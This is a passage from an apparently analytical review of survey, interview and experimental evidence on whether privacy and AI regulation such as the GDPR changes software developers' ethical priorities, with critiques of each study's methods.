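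Self-reporting can make knowledge of law and knowledge of ethics appear related when they are not. A confident person may claim to know every principle and law on the list, while a cautious person may claim very few. With enough people of each kind, the two sets of answers will be correlated even if no one has read any of the laws or principles. A simple check would be to include an invented law and see who claims to know it.

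The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, just as the survey began, and its first bans didn't apply until February 2025, so no one in the survey could have learned about ethics by complying with it. If the Act did influence respondents, it must have been through news, training or preparation for its requirements. That would fit the expressive theory of law, but it wouldn't show what happens once regulators start imposing fines.

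In a further analysis, each extra point of familiarity with the eight initiatives was associated with a score 0.348 points higher for how often people consider ethics. The paper concludes that such knowledge "drives ethical practice", but a one-off survey can't show that one causes the other. The paper also reports that the link is equally strong in every region, but the test statistic for this is negative, which is impossible when that kind of test is run correctly.

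Location was among the candidate predictors, but LASSO never selected it. This may be an artefact of the method rather than evidence that regional law has no effect. If European law works by making people familiar with regulation, location would add nothing to a model that already includes familiarity. The first model also predicts average familiarity with all nine principles, so it couldn't show why privacy comes first, even if every link in it were causal.

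### Different laws, similar habits

An earlier survey shows more clearly the gap between knowing a law and working differently because of it. *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 362 people in software teams between February and April 2023, including 189 who lived in the United States and 132 in the EU or the UK.

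Familiarity with privacy laws differed clearly by region. In the EU and the UK, 89% of respondents were at least somewhat familiar with the GDPR, compared with 71% in the United States. For California's privacy act, the figures were 11% in the EU and the UK and 49% in the United States.

American and non-American developers were about equally likely to say that their team had written a privacy impact assessment, that they knew about privacy by design, or that they used protective technologies such as encryption. None of the differences was close to statistically significant, with p-values ranging from 0.26 to 0.62. Comparing the United States with only the EU and the UK gave the same results.

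Prybylo and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations for this. Early in the paper they write that an organisation's culture determines its privacy practices and that regional regulation has no influence. Later they suggest that the regions look alike because they have similar legal duties, such as those in the GDPR and in HIPAA, the American law on health information. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it has no comparison group of developers who aren't subject to privacy law.

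A third possibility is that few developers anywhere have much contact with what the law requires. Only 14% of those who answered said that their team had written an impact assessment, and about a quarter didn't know. The GDPR requires one only for high-risk processing, and a legal department may write it without telling the engineers, so the low figure doesn't prove that companies were breaking the law. But an assessment can't change what engineers notice if they never hear about it.

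The responses from South Africa offer slight evidence of symbolic compliance. The law there requires organisations to have an information officer, and 69% of managers and developers said that their company had a privacy officer or someone similar, compared with 42% in the EU and the UK. The 69% figure is consistent with a group of only 13 people, so the difference may be due to chance. If it's real, it shows that the law led companies to create a job title, but not that it changed their products.

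The survey may have hidden a regional difference because people knew in advance that the questions would be about privacy. The Americans and Europeans who agreed to take it may care more about privacy than their colleagues do. If most of the people in both samples do, the survey will understate the difference between the two populations.

Researchers can also ask developers directly whether the GDPR changed anything. In *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026), 75% of the 156 developers surveyed agreed with the statement "Since the GDPR, I feel that people care more about their privacy." This fits the idea that a law informs people about what others value. But developers could agree that people in general care more without caring more themselves. Their agreement also doesn't show that the GDPR caused the change. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook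 data, broke two months before the GDPR began to apply and could have had the same effect.

### Did privacy come first in four surveys?

The claim that developers rank privacy first comes in large part from a review by Deng and colleagues. The review reports that privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared ethical principles, but the original papers support a weaker claim.

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), the oldest of the four, compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the American public. Respondents chose the five most important values for AI from a list of twelve. The public favoured safety, performance and privacy, while practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did. The written results don't list privacy as the practitioners' top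 choice. When respondents rated values for particular systems, practitioners gave privacy lower scores than the public did.

Another part of the same study is better evidence of the priority people give to privacy. Jakesch and colleagues described systems such as one that rejects loan applications, and told people that treating everyone equally might require more sensitive data. They then asked whether the developers should put fairness or privacy first. The team that would need data on shoppers' ethnicity to check its model for bias faces almost exactly this choice. In every group, including the practitioners, more people chose privacy than fairness. More people also put privacy ahead of performance than the reverse.

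The preference for privacy over fairness was weakest for bank loans and strongest for targeted advertising. People seem to have weighed what was at stake, since an unfair loan decision can leave somebody without a home and an unfair advert usually does little harm. A single ranking of principles can't show this variation, because a developer may sincerely put privacy first in one project and fairness first in the next.

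*AI Ethics*, the survey of practitioners and lawmakers in twenty countries, measured how many respondents agreed that each principle matters. In the full sample, privacy came third with 69.7%, behind transparency (77.8%) and accountability (71.7%). All 52 practitioners in the paper's ranking backed transparency and 43 backed privacy, which put six principles ahead of privacy, including sustainability and human dignity. Most of the six led privacy by a single person, so the order below transparency means very little, but privacy did not come first in either group.

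Pant and colleagues surveyed 100 AI practitioners for a study published in 2024. Baldwin and colleagues report that the practitioners were most familiar with privacy and had a limited grasp of fairness, accountability and transparency. Being familiar with privacy doesn't necessarily mean prioritising it, however. Baldwin and colleagues also report that the main influences on awareness were workplace policies, personal interest and media coverage. Law isn't among them, though it could have been behind some of the workplace policies. Deng and colleagues add that the Australians in the study credited their government's AI ethics principles. Those principles are voluntary, so a government may be able to raise awareness without the threat of fines.

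The fourth survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), asked 217 software practitioners which ethical problems existed in their employer's software. About half described their concerns in writing. Privacy was the most common theme, with 42 of 164 coded responses, followed by accessibility with 19. Eight people said their company encouraged teams to gather more data than it disclosed to users, and twelve worried about breaches or how their company handled sensitive information.

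These complaints show that developers notice privacy problems, which is some evidence of ethical salience. They don't show that developers rank privacy above other principles, and they could mean that employers rank it low. A developer whose company takes excellent care of personal data would have no privacy problem to report. Olson and colleagues say that the written descriptions can't be generalised.

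Their sample also shows a problem with any comparison between countries. A third of the participants lived in Africa, and the two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones. If those two groups answer differently, the reason could be region, race or gender, and the survey has too few people in the other combinations to separate their effects. The same problem could arise in a survey that compares Europeans with everyone else. Within a single country, Jakesch and colleagues found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to put fairness above both privacy and performance. So if one country's sample had more liberals, fairness would rank higher there even if the law had no effect.

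Privacy ranks high in all four surveys, but they measured different things: importance, agreement, familiarity and observed problems. Only Jakesch and colleagues made people choose between privacy and another principle, and all their participants lived in the United States.

### If privacy leads outside the EU too

That last result counts against the simplest version of the argument about the GDPR. In 2022 the United States had no general federal privacy law, yet practitioners there preferred privacy to fairness when the two conflicted. Privacy was also the most common choice among North American analysts in Baldwin and colleagues' survey. Developers evidently don't need to work under the GDPR to put privacy first. The GDPR could still strengthen a preference they would have had anyway, and the surveys are too small or too loosely worded to rule that out.

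The stronger claim could still hold through the Brussels effect. If American companies follow European rules at home, American developers may have picked up their priorities from the GDPR. Prybylo and colleagues provide some support for that premise. The Americans in their survey were more likely to know the GDPR (71%) than California's privacy act (49%). But even more of them (85%) knew HIPAA, an American law from 1996, so any effect of privacy law on these developers could have begun with American law.

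It would help to compare Americans who build products for European customers with Americans who don't, but none of these surveys reports that comparison. Prybylo and colleagues asked respondents who their customers were, but used the answers to check that the respondents really worked on software.

Privacy might also rank highest for reasons that have little to do with law. Baldwin and colleagues point out that digital privacy is an older concern than the other principles and may feel more tangible. Developers can encrypt a database or restrict access to it and know they have done something to protect privacy. Tools can rarely settle whether a system is fair, because a team first has to decide what counts as fair. If developers tend to rank highly the principles they know how to act on, privacy would come near the top in both the United States and the European Union.

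The results may also partly reflect what developers mean by "privacy". When Prybylo and colleagues asked for definitions, programmers and testers mostly described control over who can access data. Among developers who listed the privacy technologies they used, 70% mentioned encryption and fewer than 10% mentioned anonymity or pseudonymity. Much of this is ordinary security, which companies want for their own protection whether or not they are regulated.

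The GDPR requires more than keeping data secure. A team could encrypt three years of shoppers' messages, limit access to four engineers and then train its model on every message, including those about medical treatment. It would have protected privacy as many developers define it, but it would still have to justify using the messages for a new purpose and keeping so many of them. Asking developers about those two decisions would test the GDPR's influence better than asking about "privacy", because companies have much less reason to care about these decisions without a law.

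## Interviews and workplace studies

A questionnaire can record that a developer puts privacy first, but it seldom captures why. An interviewer can ask why, as well as who ordered a table deleted and what happened when a colleague objected. Most research on AI ethics in companies uses interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used them, with 27 participants on average. Only 28 used surveys, two ran controlled experiments, and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people at their work.

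The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to August 2025 that involved people working in industry. Two of the nine reviewers annotated the papers, and the whole group helped sort the findings into themes. In the review, "many studies" refers to the number of papers, so a study of twelve people counts as much as a study of fifty. The reviewers left out research on privacy in software without AI. The GDPR applies to that software too, so much of the evidence on what the regulation means to developers lies outside the review.

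### Who credits the GDPR

Awareness of ethical principles was consistently higher in the studies of European developers. In Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, France, Denmark, Norway and Finland, developers often said they knew the principles, especially privacy and security, because of the GDPR. Developers in the United States and the United Kingdom more often mentioned public debate or their employer's policies. Some recalled first taking the subject seriously when their company announced a policy on it.

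The British part of that finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that law influences developers directly. The GDPR applied in the UK from the start, and the UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, so British developers should have given similar answers to German ones. Perhaps British companies based their policies on the GDPR and their developers saw only the policies. The law would then have had the same influence in both countries, but British developers would have attributed it to company policy. Or perhaps British developers did answer differently from Americans, but the difference is hidden because Deng and colleagues describe the two groups together.

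By one count in the review, 130 of the 161 papers included participants from the United States, 62 included participants from the UK or the rest of Europe, and nine included participants from Asia. (A later passage gives the American share as 38%, not the 80% implied by this count, with no explanation.) The finding about European awareness also comes from comparing separate studies that used different questions and different kinds of participants.

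The order in which developers took up the principles is more informative. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Privacy was the main concern they did raise, and they connected it with the GDPR and California's privacy act, though they usually treated it as an issue for software in general. So the principle they raised early was the one backed by a well-known binding law. We would expect this if the law shaped their attention, but also if privacy was simply the older concern.

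Awareness of the other principles then rose quickly, before the AI Act's main duties applied. One researcher in the review, Vaast, interviewed 26 developers in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. They had noticed a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, and a change in who was interviewed can't explain this. ChatGPT and the first draft of the AI Act both came out between the two rounds, and the interviews can't separate their effects. But they suggest that developers' awareness can grow within three years without a new law in force.

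This evidence depends on what developers say about themselves, and some of it is more trustworthy than the rest. An engineer can usually report accurately that a privacy reviewer sent back a design in March, that the reviewer cited the GDPR, and that the team dropped two columns as a result. A few interviews like that can establish how a rule becomes a task. It is much harder for the engineer to know whether they would have cared about those columns without the GDPR. It was probably the biggest privacy event of their career, which makes it an easy explanation for their concern. A German whose family was careful about personal data might credit the law because it gave the concern a name, while someone who learned the same rules from a company template might credit the company. Both would be answering honestly but could be wrong about the cause.

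### From rule to task

Developers had a narrow idea of privacy before the GDPR. For *Privacy by designers* (2017), Hadar, Hasson and colleagues interviewed 27 people who designed software for telecoms companies, hospitals and other businesses. The interviews took place between March 2013 and February 2014, when the GDPR was still a proposal. The researchers asked each person what informational privacy is and compared the answers with eight principles that underlie most privacy laws.

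Most of the developers talked about security: passwords, hackers and leaks. About half mentioned using data only for the purpose the company collected it for. A few mentioned consent. Only one mentioned collecting less data, one mentioned telling people that the company collects their data, and one mentioned letting people see their own data. Nobody mentioned letting people correct it.

The GDPR requires much more than security, yet this narrow reading seems to have persisted after it took effect. The programmers and testers whom Prybylo and colleagues surveyed in 2023 still mostly defined privacy as control over access. These were different people answering a different questionnaire, so this isn't a proper before-and-after comparison, but it gives little sign that five years of the GDPR had changed what developers meant by privacy.

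Hadar and colleagues put most of the blame on employers. Seventeen of the 27 interviewees felt their company expected them to follow practices that conflicted with privacy, in many cases against its own written policy. One telecoms architect knew the company should delete old business data but said, "We do not delete [data]. Ever." Another sometimes wondered whether it was legal to collect certain information, but "once I'm told to leave it, I go along with the organization." The researchers call these shared expectations an organisation's privacy climate, and conclude that it almost entirely determines what developers do, regardless of the law or their own values.

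That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Developers who admit in an interview to neglecting privacy have an obvious reason to blame their employer, and the researchers didn't watch anyone work. The better climates were also in fields such as healthcare and finance, where regulation tends to be heavy, so some of the apparent effect of climate may have come from the law. The law these developers were ignoring also didn't yet carry the GDPR's fines.

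In one interview, an architect described a procedure that a telecoms company adopted after a lawsuit. The company had given a woman details of her husband's calls, from which she learned that he was having an affair. After the lawsuit that followed, the company specified what identification its staff must ask for before releasing such information. According to the architect, no law required the procedure, and the company adopted it to protect itself. The procedure also protects customers, but it deals only with checking who is calling. The company could have adopted it without anyone asking why it kept the call records for so long.

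Developers usually get procedures like this from their superiors. When none exists, they have to find out for themselves what the law requires. In *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026) watched 30 software professionals try to do this. Each received a description of a fitness app with ten possible GDPR breaches, which the researchers had designed with help from a data protection lawyer. For example, the app collected more data than it needed, had no time limit for storing data, shared users' locations and reused health data for advertising. Participants spent ten minutes looking for problems and remedies from memory, then ten minutes using the web and ten using ChatGPT, with the order of those two randomized.

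None of the three sources worked well. Participants knew too little to rely on memory and found the web pages too complicated. They liked ChatGPT best because its answers were clear, although they didn't trust its accuracy. But the answers were often generic and missed problems specific to the app. The study used GPT-4, and current models are far more capable, so they may not share this weakness. The participants were also hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and had no legal department to ask.

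However, access to an expert may help less than it should. In an earlier laboratory study, Horstmann and colleagues offered developers a privacy expert and found them reluctant to consult the expert. The researchers also cite work by Kilhoffer and colleagues on privacy engineers, who translate legal requirements into technical ones at large organisations. Those engineers did help, but their employers mostly wanted baseline compliance and were less interested in privacy as a value.

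By the time a duty under the GDPR reaches a developer, it may have passed through a lawyer, a privacy engineer and a search result. It would be surprising if everyone at the end of that chain had learned the same thing, and they haven't. Klymenko and colleagues asked their 25 AI developers, who came from 12 European countries, to rank five privacy risks by how urgently someone should deal with them:

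- misuse of AI, for example to make deepfakes;
- poor management of training data;
- models that memorise personal data and leak it;
- unintended use of what people type into a chatbot;
- attacks that extract personal data from a model.

The 25 developers ranked the risks in 23 different orders. Misuse, data management and memorisation each came first for seven developers and last for four to six.

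After six years under the same regulation, these developers agreed with each other about as much as if they had ranked the five items at random. Random ranking by 25 people would produce about 23 different rankings on average. The developers' average ranks ran from 2.72 for misuse to 3.28 for attacks, close to the 3 expected by chance for every item, and a Friedman test found no sign of agreement (p = 0.61).

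The developers gave reasons for their rankings, such as whether one risk causes others, how hard an attack is, whether a fix already exists and what had recently been in the news. Legal liability isn't among the main patterns of reasoning the researchers identified. A developer who builds a public chatbot also has good reason to rank the risks differently from one who works on an internal tool. But if the GDPR had given European developers a shared sense of what matters in privacy, some sign of it should have appeared in this study.

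The sample has problems. The researchers recruited 17 of the 25 interviewees by contacting more than 150 people on LinkedIn, and found the other eight through personal contacts and referrals. They also sent everyone the questions in advance. Google partly funded the study, and three of the six authors work there.

### Vague laws and exact rules

More than half of those 25 developers wanted regulations, standards or guidelines to improve. One asked for an "AI equivalent of GDPR", and another for clear advice on "what is okay, what is not okay". But the best-known research on privacy inside companies suggests that exact rules can backfire.

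In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) describe the EU before the GDPR as a natural laboratory, because Germany, France and Spain all had to follow the same 1995 data protection directive but each implemented it differently. They interviewed company privacy officers, regulators and others in the three countries, and compared the results with earlier interviews in the United States.

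Bamberger and Mulligan found that German and American companies managed privacy in similar ways. A senior privacy officer had access to top management, specialists worked within the business units, and privacy came up while products were still being designed. In Spain, privacy was mainly the job of a central legal staff. French companies varied more, but in both France and Spain the work concentrated on registrations and reports to the regulator. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, also covered the UK and, according to TeachPrivacy, drew on more than 100 interviews, some with engineers. The book's summary calls it surprising that the strongest practices were in Germany and the United States, the two countries with more ambiguous regulation. *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* points out that those two countries' rules differed greatly in substance.

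Their explanation is the clearest account in the literature of how a law might raise ethical salience. If a regulator specifies which forms to file, the regulator's staff are the experts, and the company needs only someone who can fill in the forms. Under a broad standard, the company can't look up the answer, so it has to hire people who can exercise judgement and give them enough authority to be useful. Those people then write training courses and checklists, which give employees who already care about privacy a way to raise it and periodically make the others stop and consider it. At the shop-software company, a developer who never thinks about shoppers would still have to explain to a colleague why the model needs three years of shoppers' messages.

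Ambiguity in the law can't be enough by itself to make companies invest in privacy, though. Bamberger and Mulligan describe H. Jeff Smith's 1994 study of seven American companies, which found that executives ignored privacy and left it to middle managers without expertise. Smith blamed the ambiguity of American law. By the time of the later interviews, the United States still had no general privacy statute, but it had a more active regulator, laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches, and a growing profession of privacy managers. This outside pressure seems to explain why companies responded to vague law by investing in privacy rather than neglecting it.

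The finding also conflicts with the theory of legal endogeneity, since Edelman and Waldman both blame ambiguity for symbolic compliance. The two sides may disagree partly because they measure success differently. Bamberger and Mulligan count a senior privacy officer with staff in every unit as a success, because research on organisations suggests that such arrangements get neglected goals taken seriously. On Waldman's account, the same officer could run an impressive programme without changing the product. Privacy officers' own accounts are weak evidence here because they have every reason to think that their work matters. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to compare what data companies in Hamburg and Madrid collected and how long they kept it, whereas the interviews cover how companies organised their privacy work.

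*EU Personal Data Protection in Policy and Practice*, a later book on several European countries, offers some support. Bamberger and Mulligan write in its foreword that it confirms their results for the UK, Germany and France, though this isn't quite an independent opinion. The GDPR offers a better test. It replaced the separate national laws with one text full of words like "necessary" and "appropriate", and it obliges many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, a role German firms already had. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, French and Spanish companies should have moved towards German practice since 2018, provided their regulators kept up the pressure.

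AI developers in several of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review worried that their ethics processes were becoming box-ticking exercises, and others said they did documentation only for compliance. The reviewers mostly attribute the problem to a lack of time, staff and money. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give ethics work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. A developer with two hours for a bias assessment will probably tick boxes whether the EU or their own company requires the form, so these complaints are weak evidence that law drives out reflection.

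Law can also help developers who want to do more about ethics. In several studies, people who cared about ethics used the risk of regulation to persuade managers to fund the work. This worked particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments, and also with laws that weren't yet in force, including the AI Act. Companies wrote policies, created jobs and set up reviews because they expected a regulator to ask about them eventually.

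In these accounts, the developers already cared about ethics, and the law gave them an argument that their managers would accept. The law changed which developers got a budget, but an outsider who saw only the new law and the new ethics team might conclude that it had changed what developers value. That argument presumably works only while the law's deadline is credible. Since these interviews, the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and nobody has yet reported what happened to the budgets.

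### Does privacy crowd out fairness?

Developers have limited time and attention, so a privacy law could leave less of both for other ethical concerns. But it could also lead them to take those concerns more seriously, since a team that has learned to consider whom a stored message might hurt may start to consider the harm from the model's mistakes too.

The interviews contain some signs of this wider concern. Bamberger and Mulligan found that German companies treated data protection as part of a broader ethical framework. Klymenko and colleagues interviewed European developers about privacy, but the GDPR had not confined these developers' attention to data protection. When they explained why misuse worried them, they talked about propaganda, fake news and mental health, and some brought up bias unprompted.

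Fairness work has also grown in countries where the GDPR applies. According to a review by Deng and colleagues, developers in studies published before 2023 mostly tested for unfairness by accident or after a scandal, if they tested at all, while more recent studies describe regular procedures. They cite seven papers for this change, and cite three of the same papers for European developers who credit the GDPR with their awareness, so such awareness and regular fairness testing can evidently coexist. This doesn't show that privacy law helped, because fairness testing became more common elsewhere too.

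Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, found a similar gap between privacy and fairness in Australia, where the GDPR does not apply. This weakens the case that the GDPR causes the gap. They interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at the national research agency, showed them the government's eight voluntary AI principles and asked which three or four mattered most in their work. The table gives the number of interviews in which each principle came up.

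| Principle | Interviews (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability | 8 |
| Human-centred values | 3 |

These researchers gave largely practical reasons for protecting privacy. They needed data from hospitals, companies and other institutions, which wouldn't share it with people they didn't trust. One participant said it didn't matter whether a partner's worry was correct, because without trust there would be no collaboration. These reasons are closer to the market explanation than the legal one, although ethics committees and privacy impact assessments also came up. The agency does a lot of work on agriculture and the environment, where fairness between groups of people may rarely be an issue, so the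 gap might be smaller at a bank.

Privacy and fairness may still conflict, but the clearest examples involve restrictions on data more than a lack of attention to fairness. Deng and colleagues report that companies have trouble recruiting marginalised users to test their systems, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Developers in finance face similar limits when they check lending models for discrimination. In every healthcare study in the review, privacy and compliance rules made it hard to share data with the clinicians whose advice the developers wanted. These developers wanted to work on fairness or safety but had trouble collecting or sharing the data they needed.

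The distinction matters for the team that wants to know whether its model writes worse replies to shoppers from ethnic minorities. If the privacy reviewer refuses to let it collect ethnicity data, the check doesn't happen, and the developers appear to put privacy above fairness. They may care more about fairness, but the law, or the reviewer's cautious reading of it, prevented the check. The EU's 2026 amendment addresses this kind of obstacle by letting more organisations use sensitive data to correct bias, but all of these interviews took place before it.

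A habit of avoiding sensitive data could do harm even without a reviewer. In one study in the review, developers who wanted to make a model fairer deleted the column that recorded people's sex. This rarely works, because a model can often infer sex from the other columns. Deleting the column also makes it harder to check the results for men and women separately. The review attributes the mistake to poor knowledge of fairness methods and does not link it to privacy training, although it looks like data minimisation applied to the wrong problem.

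A law on fairness might not fix the imbalance either. The review covers a few studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where laws against discrimination already apply alongside privacy laws. Companies in these sectors often formally required fairness testing but did not assign anyone who knew how to do it.

The most suggestive remark on displacement comes from one of the Australian researchers, whose team had "deliberately worked on data that doesn't have any privacy concerns" because other data was too difficult to use. If many developers let privacy determine which projects they take on, the effect on fairness would be hard to detect in interviews about particular systems, because careful developers would have declined to build the systems that most needed a fairness check.

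## Randomised experiments

Surveys show that developers who know more about regulation also tend to care more about ethics, but not which came first. A randomised experiment can test whether learning about regulation increases that concern. Suppose the shop-software company tosses a coin to decide whether each developer reads a page about the GDPR or a page about something else, and everyone then reviews the table of customer messages. A developer who already worried about the chemotherapy message is equally likely to get either page, so her concern can't have led her to read about the law.

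Assigning people by coin toss also balances the groups for culture, because people who grew up in privacy-minded families or countries end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the page caused the difference. The same page might still work in Munich but not in Texas, and an experiment in one place wouldn't show that.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to live under the GDPR, so they have to randomise something smaller, usually a paragraph of text. A paragraph about a law may have very different effects from the law itself.

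### Reading about regulation

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, online 2022, print 2024) comes closest to testing whether regulation changes ethical priorities. An earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), describes the experiment in detail. In August 2019 the researchers recruited American managers through SurveyMonkey. They kept 1,245 of 2,610 responses, mainly dropping people who weren't managers or whose firms had fewer than 50 employees. The managers worked in healthcare, retail and transport.

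Everyone first read that companies were adopting AI quickly. A control group then read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. The other managers read one of four texts instead:

- a general AI bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make firms report how their AI systems affect safety, bias and privacy, among other things;
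- the plans of the federal agency that regulates their sector;
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights;
- California's privacy act, which was due to take effect the following January.

The control text named most of the same ethical issues, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of mentioning regulation. All the managers then rated the importance of five issues from 1 to 5.

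All four texts increased the importance managers gave to safety, and none increased their concern about jobs, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary of the published results. The published paper also reports increases for privacy, bias and transparency. The 2019 version breaks the effects down by text and measures them in standard deviations of managers' underlying concern. An effect of 0.2 would move a manager from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. Asterisks mark effects that are significant at the 5% level.

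| Text | Safety | Privacy | Transparency | Bias | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI bill | 0.24* | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Sector agency | 0.30* | 0.09 | 0.22* | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Existing law | 0.25* | 0.22* | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| California's privacy act | 0.19* | 0.23* | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

These results are some evidence that information about a law can raise ethical concern, but weaker evidence than they appear to be. All four texts are compared with the same control group of 241 managers, so if those managers happened to care unusually little about safety, every text would appear to raise concern about it. The table also contains 20 comparisons, and after a strict correction for that number, only the sector-agency text's effect on safety remains statistically significant.

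The effects also did not closely match what the texts covered. The text on existing law dealt with negligence, hiring and firing, yet it increased managers' concern about privacy and barely changed their concern about bias. The text on the general bill explicitly covered privacy and bias but did not affect concern about either. If managers were learning from each text what lawmakers consider important, as the expressive theory of law suggests, the match should have been closer. Perhaps the texts mostly reminded them that companies can be sued.

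The laws in the existing-law text already applied to every manager in the study. If managers had been thinking about those laws, a reminder should have changed little. A law can evidently be in force for decades without managers thinking of it when they plan to use AI, so the experiment measured something closer to attention than to settled values.

The text about California's privacy act raised managers' concern about privacy by 0.23 and about the other four issues by 0.16 on average. That gap is small next to the margin of error on each estimate, so the ratings don't show that concern rose more for privacy than for the other issues. The managers who read the text may have become more cautious about everything.

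The general bill also cut the number of business processes in which managers planned to use AI by 0.55, about 16% of the average of 3.4. *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (Larsen and Lee, 2022) repeats the 16% figure. In the 2019 version, planned uses fell by about 13% under the privacy act and about 18% under existing law, while the sector-agency text had no statistically clear effect. The general bill led managers to move three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget into strategy, mostly from staff training and outside software. The researchers conclude that regulation makes firms "think", but a manager who expects lawsuits might make the same changes without caring any more about the people whose data the firm uses.

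There are three more reasons not to apply these results directly to developers. First, the participants were managers, and a manager's new concern might never reach the engineer who designs the database. Managers still matter, because they set engineers' deadlines and budgets, and 39% of those surveyed said managers were primarily responsible for AI ethics in their business, while 17% named engineers. Second, the experiment measured intentions, and nobody checked whether any company changed its plans. Third, the whole survey took about seven minutes on average, so it measured the effect only minutes after participants read a paragraph. That effect could be gone by the next morning, or yearly training could make it much larger.

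### When developers have to choose

In two experiments, people who build software made decisions instead of giving ratings. Neither experiment tested a law directly, but they help show what kinds of information affect developers' choices.

The first experiment tested a code of ethics from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 dilemmas, including how much user data to collect and whether to report a problem. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.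 For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, modelled on Volkswagen's cheating in diesel emissions tests, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would build the test-evading software, and half of them had seen the code.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the code would have had to change the answers of more than a quarter of them for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting it. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague appeal rather than with no guidance. Still, it offers little support for the idea that writing down the right principles will change how developers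 act. A law might have more effect than the code, because a company can ignore the ACM without risking a fine.

News may be more memorable than principles. Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the dilemma, and none of them would build the software, while students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to build it. But this comparison wasn't randomised, and students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

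In the second experiment, changing the wording of a single choice had a large effect. In *Deciding on Personalized Ads*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) asked 400 people with experience of developing mobile apps to set up advertising for two imaginary apps, a game and a personal finance manager. Participants chose between personalised ads, which use data about each person's behaviour, and non-personalised ones. Each participant saw one of six versions of the choice.

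| What the wording emphasised | Chose non-personalised ads |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 31% |
| Higher or lower revenue | 25% |
| A label that users would see in the app store | 39% |
| Higher revenue against higher privacy | 45% |
| Restricted or unrestricted data processing | 51% |
| Higher or lower user privacy | 69% |

The paper describes developers who saw the privacy wording as 11.06 times more likely to choose non-personalised ads. That number is an odds ratio from a statistical model, so it exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of shares. The share of developers choosing non-personalised ads slightly more than doubled, from 31% to 69%, which is still a big effect for a few words. The wording about data processing also had a clear effect, while the other three versions did not differ significantly from the control.

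This looks more like a change in ethical salience than in ethical priority. The developers' values hadn't changed during the survey, but the privacy wording pointed out a consequence that many of them would otherwise have overlooked or ignored. When the screen also mentioned revenue, the share choosing non-personalised ads fell back to 45%. The revenue was also hypothetical, and "higher user privacy" is plainly the more respectable answer to give a researcher, so developers with real income at stake would probably choose it less often.

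The timing of the information may explain why a few words worked here when a whole code of ethics didn't. Participants in the ACM experiment read general principles and then had to work out how to apply them to each dilemma, whereas the ad screen linked a specific option to its consequence at the moment of decision. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible guess, but it suggests that a privacy law will influence developers more if it changes their tools than if they read about it once a year.

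Tahaei and colleagues modelled two of these screens on pages in Google's AdMob, a widely used advertising service, that help developers comply with privacy law. The control wording follows the page for the GDPR, and the data-processing wording follows the page for California's privacy act. The shares of participants choosing non-personalised ads differed by 20 percentage points between the two. This shows how much the company that writes a compliance screen can influence what a law means to a developer, and an advertising company has an obvious interest in personalised ads. It doesn't show that California's law is better, since the laws don't dictate the wording.

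The developers also rarely gave the law as their reason. About 70% correctly said that the GDPR would apply to the apps, but only 12 of the 400 mentioned complying with regulation when asked for the biggest reason for their choices, while 166 mentioned revenue and 161 mentioned users' privacy. This suggests that few of them consciously consulted the law when they chose. The answers don't rule out an earlier influence, because a developer who learned to care about privacy from the GDPR might well give "privacy" as the reason.

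Complaints from users may also prompt developers to act on privacy. Akgul and Mazurek (2026), in *Nudging Developers Toward Privacy*, showed 42 app developers a report on what reviewers had written about privacy in the developers' apps. Afterwards, 29 (69%) said they were more inclined to act, for example by adding or removing features. The developers reported this change in intentions themselves, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with developers who saw no report.

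### Law that works through customers

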